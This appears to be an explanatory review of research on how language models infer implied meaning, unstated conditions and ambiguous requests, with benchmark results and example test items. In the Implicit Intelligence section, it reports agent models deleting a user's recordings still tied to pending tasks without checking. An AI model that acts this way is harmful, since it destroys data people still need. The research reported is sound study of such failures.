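Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also removed the conversation and asked the models whether the implied belief was true. Two of the large models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and seven smaller ones scored perfectly on the "some" items. One of these beliefs was that some, but not all, places "nail them for tax", which sounds true whether or not anybody has just said "some". The perfect scores in the table are therefore not evidence that models inferred anything from the word, though the models may still be able to do so.

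The control also changes which model looks best on dialogue. The correct answer for recognition is always "true", so a model that tends to answer "true" will score well. Llama 3.3 scored 0.60 on the natural dialogues and 0.64 when the dialogue was left out. On the invented dialogues, it scored 0.77 with the dialogue and 0.88 without it. GPT-5.4, when it reasoned first, did better with the dialogue than without it, scoring 0.81 against 0.44 on the invented dialogues and 0.44 against 0.20 on the natural ones. The wording of the question changed a little between the two conditions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.4's answers clearly depended on what the speakers said, but there is no sign that Llama's high scores did.

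### Conditionals

A test can detect a model that always agrees, or always reads literally, by using sentences of the same form that call for different answers. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) did this with sentences containing "if" in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. When told that Paul has not mowed it, most people conclude that he did not get the money. Mary also says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The pizza is presumably there even though John is not hungry. Philosophers call the second kind of sentence a *biscuit conditional*, after an example about biscuits on a sideboard.

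Suppose Mary tells John, "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you," and "If you're hungry, there's pizza." In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so logic doesn't determine whether John gets paid if he doesn't mow, or whether there is pizza if he isn't hungry. People usually infer that he won't be paid but that there is pizza either way. To infer this, a hearer has to consider why Mary would mention the lawn or John's hunger. Mowing is a condition for payment, while hunger is only a reason to mention the pizza.

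The study tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each model answered all three sets of questions in each language, which gave 75 sets of answers per language to compare with those of 76 to 81 people. People drew the expected conclusion from sentences like the one on mowing at least 88% of the time, but gave the expected answer to biscuit conditionals only 57% of the time.

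Most of the 25 models applied one rule to both kinds of conditional. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to classical logic, and eight others read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3, one of those eight, had the highest accuracy of all the models because its rule gave the expected answer for 97% of the mowing sentences. It gave the expected answer for only 17% of the biscuit conditionals. If the researchers had tested only the mowing sentences, its score would have looked like evidence that it grasps what speakers imply.

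The result is good evidence that these models did not adapt their reading to the speaker's likely purpose, but weaker evidence that they were wrong. A model that replied that Mary's words leave the question open would have given a defensible answer and been marked wrong. Since the researchers counted the biscuit reading as correct, a model that answered exactly as people do would score only 57% on it. The study dates from October and November 2025, and its finding that reasoning models did no better than others needs checking on newer models.

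*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found a milder form of this rigidity. On one rating scale, people averaged 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for those with "only". The language model in the study showed the same pattern with more extreme ratings, averaging 1.41 and 5.00.

### Longer reasoning and literal readings

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how long they reason. This let Kou and colleagues vary how much a model reasoned without changing the model itself. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, longer reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or", or both. The share of "some" sentences that GPT-5 took to imply "not all" fell by 21 percentage points.

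They also stopped the reasoning part-way and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B took "some" to imply "not all" in 36% of cases before any reasoning, in 52% after the first 128 tokens, and in 1% by the end. In 67% of runs, it chose "not all" when stopped at an earlier point but gave the literal reading as its final answer.

Reasoning instead helped models with implicatures that depend more on the situation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions rose by 17.5 percentage points, and none of the 14 models tested on it became significantly worse. Longer reasoning therefore makes models worse at only certain kinds of implicature, apparently because it leads them to treat "some" and "or" as terms in a logic problem.

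Whether a model is wrong not to infer "not all" from "some" depends on the item. A typical item is "Some teenagers criticize Guy," with nothing about who is speaking or what they know. Under the Rational Speech Acts model, those facts determine how strong the implicature should be, so a careful reader could decline to draw it. When Kou and colleagues reran ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered its recognition score for "some" from 100% to 65% but raised its cancellation score from 46% to 94%. Without reasoning, the model always inferred "not all" and often kept that inference after the speaker took it back.

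### Why some studies find that models match people

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) found a more favourable result for at least one model with *PILAPS*, a test of 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Its hardest part uses longer dialogues from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language took this part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these speakers and three of the eight models. "Maxims" covers remarks that imply something by breaking one of Grice's maxims.

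| | English jokes | English irony | English maxims | Chinese jokes | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks, with its built-in reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Most other models scored well below the native speakers. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from which models they test. A study that averages over many models, several of them small or old, will report a gap that the best current model may have closed. Scores also depended on the language of the test. On average, models from Chinese developers did slightly better in Chinese than in English, while those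 from American developers scored 66% in English and 56% in Chinese.

All eight models did worse on the television dialogues than on short invented stories that tested the same three skills, just as models in ImplicatureX did worse on natural dialogue than on invented exchanges. A long conversation gives a model more to combine, and its speakers did not design their remarks to have one clear implication.

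Because the dialogue is famous, Gemini may also have read the scripts in training and recalled some answers. The researchers changed the characters' names but mostly kept the original wording, and the correct answer to each joke item was the punchline from the script. Gemini's largest leads over people were on jokes, by 12 points in English and 18 in Chinese. For irony and maxims, the researchers wrote the answer options themselves, so Gemini's strong results there are harder to explain by recall.

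Prompts can also close the gap between models and humans. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a short summary of Grice's theory and told them to reason according to it. They tested the models on five of the seven tasks from Hu and colleagues' study. Every model improved by 3 to 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o scored higher than humans. In the larger models, just naming the theory raised scores by 1 to 3%.

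This could mean that the models already had the ability and needed a reminder to use it. The prompt could also have just steered them away from the literal option, which would help even if they reasoned no better, because all five tasks test non-literal meaning. PILAPS gives some support to the second explanation. When Cao, Korhonen and Liu told models to think about the speaker's state of mind, a smaller share of the errors were literal, but on the short stories the errors shifted towards other wrong interpretations. Some models improved overall, while Gemini got slightly worse.

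Llama 3.3's results show how much depends on scoring. It had the best recognition score of the large models on ImplicatureX's natural dialogues, where the correct answer was always "True". It also came first on conditionals, where one fixed rule was enough to answer half the critical items correctly. It scored far below people on PILAPS, where the wrong options included tempting literal readings and the position of the right answer gave no clue. The PILAPS result is the best guide of the three to whether the model grasps what speakers imply.

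### Multiple choice and conversation

Most of these scores come from a choice between fixed answers, and some come from probabilities that chatbot users never see. A model might give "False" a slightly higher probability than "True" and still respond well to the same hint in conversation, in which case the tests understate what models can do.

The problem remains when models write their own answers. Morosi and colleagues gave their models no options to choose from, and most still applied a single rule to every "if". In ImplicatureX, the researchers counted the answers that the GPT models generated, but read the other models' probabilities directly. The GPT models did no better on natural dialogue.

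Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on the same models, using 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words such as "good" and "excellent". One method measured the probability a model gave to "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good". The others prompted the model to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Direct probabilities usually gave lower scores, and the two kinds of score were only weakly related. This partly supports the objection, but the lower scores may reflect the method more than the models. People seldom say that a film is good and then add that it isn't excellent, because the hearer can already infer it. The study also used only small, older models.

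Fixed options can also make a model look better, because they put the implied meaning into words and the model only has to recognise it. Cho's models did much better when they chose between two interpretations than when they judged one at a time. *VakyArth* (2026) found a persistent difference in four Indian languages between scores on multiple-choice questions and scores on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models' errors in those languages also tended towards the literal reading.

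The most direct evidence about conversation comes from readers' judgments of models' replies. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) prompted models to make the user's implied intention explicit. Participants rated these replies as more relevant and of higher quality than ordinary ones, and more often preferred them in direct comparisons. The ordinary replies therefore had room to improve, but a detailed prompt can improve a reply without revealing a hint the model had missed.

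A better test would let a model carry on the conversation and check whether its reply fits what the speaker implied. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues decided against this because people would have to judge every reply. Kou and colleagues tried using another language model to judge open answers. Its agreement with human judges was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they based their main results on questions with fixed choices.

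## Whether models notice a condition that nobody stated

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, and added: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). But he has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. The prompt doesn't state this condition. Noticing it takes no special knowledge, but the prompt mentions a short distance, and people usually walk short distances.

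### The test of 53 models

Four days later, Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* how the models answered the question. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Forty-two of the 53 chose to walk, typically because the distance was short and walking would save fuel.

Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 gave both answers, and 33 always answered "walk". A perfect score doesn't prove a model is reliable, since a model that answers "drive" 93% of the time has nearly an even chance of doing so ten times in a row.

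The company Rapidata gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven out of ten, but its score is how often a single system got it right, while 71.5% is the share of people who did, each answering once. Some of those who got it wrong may have answered too quickly to think, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

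Some models answered "drive" for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro cited studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency and answered that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. When Wunderlich repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument every time but now recommended walking. Other models came close to the right reason but still gave the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash would need the car there, then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

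### Selectivity

The Sonar models' explanations showed that they had answered "drive" for the wrong reasons. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "drive" is ambiguous evidence without an explanation. A model may say it because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is the safe answer to questions of this kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, got a perfect score, which is surprising because the later and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four out of ten. Flash Lite may have noticed the condition, or it may just tend to answer "drive".

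To find out, a tester can ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car no longer has to be there, so a model that was responding to the condition should now say "walk". A model that always prefers driving will still say "drive". The two questions form a minimal pair, and Li and colleagues use such pairs to define a score. They call driving the constraint-heavy action, meaning the one that would satisfy the condition. In plainer terms, it is the cautious choice. They measure two probabilities:

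- **pA** is the probability that the model makes the cautious choice when the condition applies.
- **pR** is the probability that it makes the cautious choice when a changed fact has removed the condition.

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model that ignores the condition has a selectivity of 0, whichever answer it prefers. A model that follows the condition perfectly has a selectivity of 1. Li and colleagues also convert selectivity into an accuracy score by averaging the model's accuracy on the two versions. Since the cautious choice is wrong once the condition is gone, accuracy on that version is 1 − pR:

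paired score = ½(pA + 1 − pR) = (1 + S)/2

A model can go wrong in two ways. *Over-activation* is making the cautious choice when nothing requires it, and its rate is pR. *Under-activation* is missing a condition that applies, and its rate is 1 − pA. An ordinary test, which asks only questions where the condition applies, reports pA. Subtracting the paired score shows how far that overstates the model's ability:

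pA − ½(pA + 1 − pR) = ½(pR − (1 − pA)) = ½(over-activation − under-activation)

An ordinary test therefore flatters any model that over-activates more often than it under-activates. The table shows three imaginary models and one real one.

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Paired score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| Always walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
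| Follows the condition perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from 100 everyday scenarios. It never missed a condition, so it would have got full marks on an ordinary test. But it made the cautious choice in 18% of the cases where caution was unnecessary. The overstatement of 0.09 is half that rate.

### Changing the distance

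Li and colleagues also tested how the condition and the distance each affect a model's answer. They used seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly: five of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. At each distance they divided the model's probability of "walk" by its probability of "drive" and took the logarithm. A positive score means that "walk" is more probable, a negative score means that "drive" is, and zero means that the two are equally probable.

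The score for the coffee shop should start high and fall as the distance grows. A model that treated the condition as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at any distance, so its curve would be flat and always below zero. None of the seven models produced such a curve. Each model's car-wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee-shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre.

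At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The need to wash the car lowered its preference for walking, but the odds still favoured walking to the car wash by more than 100 to 1. It switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

Only gpt-oss-120b favoured driving in the standard question, where the car wash is 100 metres away. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest drop was enough to change its answer. Its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew. Judged on the standard question alone, it would have seemed to be the only model that understood the unstated condition.

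The noisy-channel rule would produce a constant drop if the models treated "wash my car" as one more piece of evidence for driving, because the rule multiplies probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms. This is a sensible way to combine clues, but the need for the car should outweigh any distance, and in most of these models the drop was too small. A larger drop can be enough in practice. When the user had to carry a heavy purchase home, four of the six models tested made the right choice at every distance, although distance still affected their scores.

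The models in the sweep had to answer without writing any reasoning first, which is an important limitation. The form of the question matters too. In Wunderlich's test, where models did give reasons, gpt-oss-120b answered "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### One hundred minimal pairs

To see how far the failure extends, Li and colleagues first gave 14 models a broader set of 500 prompts. These covered five kinds of condition:

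- **Presence:** something must be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the chosen means must be able to do the job, as walking cannot if the user has to move a sofa.
- **Validity:** a precondition must hold, such as having sound tyres before driving.
- **Scope:** the place must offer the service, which a petrol station may not if the user needs a tyre repaired.
- **Procedure:** the user must complete a required step or arrive at the right time, for example while a shop is open.

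Presence conditions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Average accuracy was 61.5% on these and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds. However, the versions with the condition removed differed from the originals by ten words on average, so a model's answer could have changed for reasons other than the missing condition.

They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Five people judged each version. A pair qualified only if at least four preferred the cautious action when the condition applied and at least four preferred the other action when it didn't. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues finalized each batch of pairs before showing it to any model, then had ten models choose between the two actions seven times per version.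 The table gives results for four of the models and the human raters, with a separate column for how often each chose the cautious action when a presence condition applied.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
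| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had higher selectivity than the raters, and by a tiny margin. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because their own judgments decided which pairs to keep. All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so an ordinary test would have overstated every model's ability. It would also have ranked them differently, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first on pA but fourth on selectivity.

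These results are better evidence of inference than a correct answer to the car-wash question. In 81 of the 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the cautious choice when the condition applied and the other choice when it didn't, though the two versions differed by only a few words. Association could still account for some of this, since people often mention couches together with vans. In the other 19 pairs, the model usually made the cautious choice in both versions, so its usual answer did not depend on the condition.

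Over-activation can be reasonable as advice. Driving to collect a lamp wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of going, so a model that wasn't sure whether the condition applied would be wise to recommend driving. But a low score still means that the model's answer depends less on the condition than people's answers do, and some models also make the more serious mistake of recommending walking when the car is needed. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car and the shop was across the street, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

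### Prompts that seem to fix the failure

Jo tested which instructions would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car-wash question correctly. With no instructions, it said "walk" in all 20 attempts. Giving it facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised its score only to 30%. Telling it to use a framework from job-interview coaching raised the score to 85% without adding any facts. The framework covers the situation, task, action and result in that order, so the model had to write down the task before recommending anything. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

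*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. The framework worked in all 100 attempts on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Jo put it inside the instructions of a real interview-coaching program, which were more than 60 lines long, the score fell to 0% or 30%, depending on the user profile. Those instructions encouraged the model to give its answer first. In one case, it began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the framework and concluded that the user had to drive.

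Jo's experiments don't show whether the framework made the model more selective, because they contain no question like the one about the gift card. A prompt that makes a model focus on the car might also make it recommend driving when the car is irrelevant. Li and colleagues tested this with three prompts on four models. They asked each model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, and that gain was just 0.04.

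The prompts helped little for two main reasons. First, the four models already made the cautious choice in 87% to 100% of the cases that required it, which left little room for improvement. Second, their more common mistake was over-activation, and encouraging a model to look for conditions doesn't help with that. When GPT-5.4 had to list the necessary conditions, its pA barely changed but its pR rose by 0.05, so its selectivity fell. A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, had a much larger effect on DeepSeek R1. It raised pR by 0.31 and left pA almost unchanged, which cut selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

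An overall score can hide such effects. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51% to 58%. But its score fell from 67% to 57% on the prompts where a condition applied, which the instruction was meant to help with. The gain came from prompts where the condition had been removed. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in that set, so the two tests do not agree completely. They differ in format and scoring, which makes it hard to say why.

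Using a language model to grade the answers can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues gave a grader the correct answer to each question and told it which condition the scenario was about. When that condition no longer applied, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they left the condition out of the instructions, the grader made no mistakes.

### Knowledge that models have but do not use

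After Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user to walk, Jo asked how the car would get washed that way, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The question was leading, but the model must already have had the information that washing a car requires the car. Its first answer did not use that information.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure on a larger scale. Its test, SaliTrap, appeared in July 2026 and contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests also include numbers that could prompt a calculation. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and not offer a plan that ignores it. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed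 less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that made a strong model fail. They tried each request on the model and rewrote it if the model passed.

In many of the failures, the model pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues took all such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time. They conclude that salient details suppress common sense that the models already have.

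That conclusion is convincing for the cases Wu and colleagues retested, but those were the easiest to explain, because the model had already mentioned the problem and so clearly knew about it. They did not retest answers in which the model proceeded without mentioning the problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of each model's total. The models may have had the knowledge in those cases too, and Jo's results suggest that they often would.

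A short instruction to check whether the task was feasible also greatly improved the scores of the two models tested with it. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. This improvement, like Jo's, therefore needs to be checked on similar requests that a model can fulfil.

### One right answer and consistent ones

When Wunderlich repeated the question, only five of the 11 models that were right the first time were right in all ten later runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of inconsistency in 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names or layout.

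The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

The drop is partly arithmetic, because a small error rate adds up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have answered a whole group correctly only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and was nearly always right on the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a single question reveals only the second kind of problem,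 so a tester also needs variations on it.

Like SaliTrap, this test contains only questions that at least one model had failed, though the researchers collected them before most of the 18 models came out. It also provides little evidence about whether models notice unstated conditions, because nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and only 28 of the 544 questions were about implied meaning or everyday physical reasoning.

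### Whether recall now explains the right answer

The models that earned the five perfect scores in February could not have been recalling the car-wash question. Wunderlich published the scores four days after the original post, and the models had already finished training. They could have read an older riddle like it.

The question has since become famous. A discussion of it on the technology forum Hacker News drew 943 comments, and several research papers quote both the question and the answer. Both probably appear many times in the training data of any model trained after February 2026, and a model that can search the web may look up the answer. In a later comparison by Opper, the company behind Wunderlich's test, one model justified the answer "drive" by stating that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Its response included numbered references, so it had probably found the published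 results online. In another comparison on Opper's site, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, which were both released in 2025 before the question existed, still answered "walk".

The studies described here did not test GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on the original question. If those models now answer "drive", they are probably recalling the answer, so it would be weak evidence that they noticed the condition. Familiar material can still mislead them. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given.

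New examples of the same kind of condition are more informative. Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 in July 2026, five months after the question spread, and GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the presence conditions. They acknowledge that the question's fame may have raised some models' scores when a condition applied. Paired scoring partly corrects for this, because a model that has only memorised "drive" should also wrongly recommend driving to buy the gift card.

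## When a request leaves too much out

At the car wash, a person who thinks of the car knows what to do, but other requests leave out something the listener can't work out by thinking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine standing in a small kitchen with two closed cabinets when a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The friend has one cabinet in mind, but the listener can't tell which from the request or the kitchen.

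This request is incomplete because opening either cabinet would fit the words. Unlike an implicature, it doesn't give the hearer enough information to work out what is meant. Barb gave Alan enough to work out that she wasn't going to the party, but the friend may not have noticed that there are two cabinets. Someone who confidently opens the left one has made a faulty inference even if the pots are there, because nothing favoured the left.

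Context often supplies what a request leaves out. An assistant with access to a user's calendar, for example, can look up which meeting she means. If the assistant can't work out or look up what's missing, it has to guess or ask.

### When to ask

Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about every small doubt. The usual rule from decision theory is to ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

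chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a user has an April draft and a May draft of a report, and refers to "the old draft". The assistant is 80% sure she means the April one. Answering a question about which draft she means would take her ten seconds. If the assistant opens the wrong file, she loses five seconds, but if it permanently deletes the wrong one, she loses two hours rewriting it.

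| Request | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the old draft" | 20% | 5 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds | Guess |
| "Delete the old draft" | 20% | 7,200 seconds | 1,440 seconds | 10 seconds | Ask |

The ambiguity is the same in both rows. Asking before the deletion is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is more than 1 in 720. Asking before opening the file is never worthwhile, because even a mistake that was certain to happen would be less trouble than the question.

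This simple version assumes that the answer will remove all doubt. The more general rule in *Value of Information* (2026) compares how well the assistant can expect to do with and without the answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. A question is worth less if the user may not be able to answer it. *CATWAY* (2026) applies the same rule to robots. In that paper, a reply can clarify an ambiguous instruction but does not make an unsafe one any safer. The assistant may also be able to avoid the choice easily, for example by moving the draft to a folder from which the user can restore it.

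People's choices broadly follow the rule. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, 125 people chose replies for characters such as a bartender answering a customer who asks, "What drinks do you have?" When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, people tended to list everything if the bar had four drinks, but were more likely to ask about the customer's preference if it had eight. In the other experiment, people rated how likely they would be to respond to an instruction in various ways. Making the instruction ambiguous between two actions raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points out of 100, and adding a third possible action raised it no further. Raising the stakes, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, had a much smaller effect. However, the situations were imaginary, and people might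 be more careful in real ones.

### Implicit Intelligence

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether models look for what a request leaves out. They work at Labelbox, a company that supplies data for training AI. Their 205 scenarios each give a model a short request and control of a simulated iPhone, and fall into four categories:

- **Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios):** someone who silences their phone for a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through.
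- **Catastrophic risk (56):** a request to delete old documents to free up space does not extend to files that have no backup.
- **Privacy and security (46):** before forwarding an email thread to a new supplier, the model should remove internal comments about pricing.
- **Accessibility (33):** a user with poor sight who wants help with video calling also needs larger text.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone using a file that lists the phone's current settings, the available actions and some hidden rules about what each action does. The model under test sees the request and the available actions, but not the settings or the rules, so it has to check to learn, for example, that a file has no backup. A third model then compares the outcome with a list of criteria, and the model under test passes only if the outcome meets all of them.

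In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The user asks only to connect the AirPods, but stereo sound sends different channels to the two ears, so each listener might miss part of the recording. The phone's balance setting also heavily favours the right ear. GPT-5 paired and connected the AirPods, then checked the audio settings to make sure each person would hear the full podcast. It switched to mono, which plays the same sound in both ears, and centred the balance. Under one of the hidden rules, switching to mono pauses the podcast, so GPT-5 then resumed playback. Its actions met all four criteria.

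GPT-5's stated reason for checking fits the user's goal, which suggests inference. But the short list of available actions included switching to mono, and seeing that option may have prompted the idea. A tester could find out by repeating the test with the same actions but a user who is listening alone with both earbuds and would lose the stereo effect in mono.

The best of the 16 models in the paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios and met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. On Labelbox's later leaderboard, *Implicit intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2%. Two newer models scored lower, Claude Opus 4.7 with 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 43.9%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the order may be partly due to chance. But both newer models also took fewer steps per scenario than their predecessors, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found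 that models often failed because they acted without looking around first. Reasoning for longer changed no model's score on the leaderboard by more than 3.5 points.

Even the leading models sometimes made serious mistakes. In another scenario, a user wants to delete old interview recordings. Four of the six are past their deletion date, but two of those are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Labelbox reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four based on their dates. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2% of the scenarios, checked Reminders and kept the two that the user still needed.

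Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not let models ask questions, because they had in mind assistants that work in the background. A model that would have asked before deleting the recordings had to act or give up. As with SaliTrap, the scores are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. No scenario has a matched version without the condition, so the test can't measure selectivity.

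### CAR-bench

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates a car's voice assistant that can ask the driver, played by another language model, for clarification. In 50 of the tasks, the driver's request is ambiguous, and the assistant must first try to resolve the ambiguity from information it can look up, such as the driver's saved preferences. It should ask the driver only if more than one option remains. It fails if it guesses wrongly or asks about something it could have looked up.

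In an example from Kirmayr and colleagues, a driver asks an assistant to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. Her saved preference is halfway. The assistant checks the weather, warns her that it is raining and −9°C, and gets her confirmation. But it never checks her preferences, and it opens the sunroof completely.

Each model attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed correctly.

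| Model | Complete requests, all three attempts | Ambiguous requests, all three attempts | Ambiguous requests, at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 46 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 36 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 22 | 46 |

No model passed more than half of the ambiguous tasks consistently. Some failures had nothing to do with ambiguity, because an assistant also fails if it breaks one of the car's 19 rules, such as by not checking the weather before opening the sunroof. But models did far better on the complete requests, where the same rules apply. Kirmayr and colleagues also ran GPT-5 five times, inspected its failures, and found four ambiguous tasks that it failed only because the simulated driver made mistakes.

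In about 90% of its failures on ambiguous requests, GPT-5 acted too soon, either by guessing or by asking the driver before looking for the answer itself. It got 68% of the tasks right at least once, so it could often find the right approach but did not do so reliably.

### Inferring personal preferences

The driver's preference for a half-open sunroof was on record, so the assistant only had to look it up. Often, an assistant has to infer a person's preferences from what they have done before. A good estimate gives it a better prior for that person, so it has less reason to ask.

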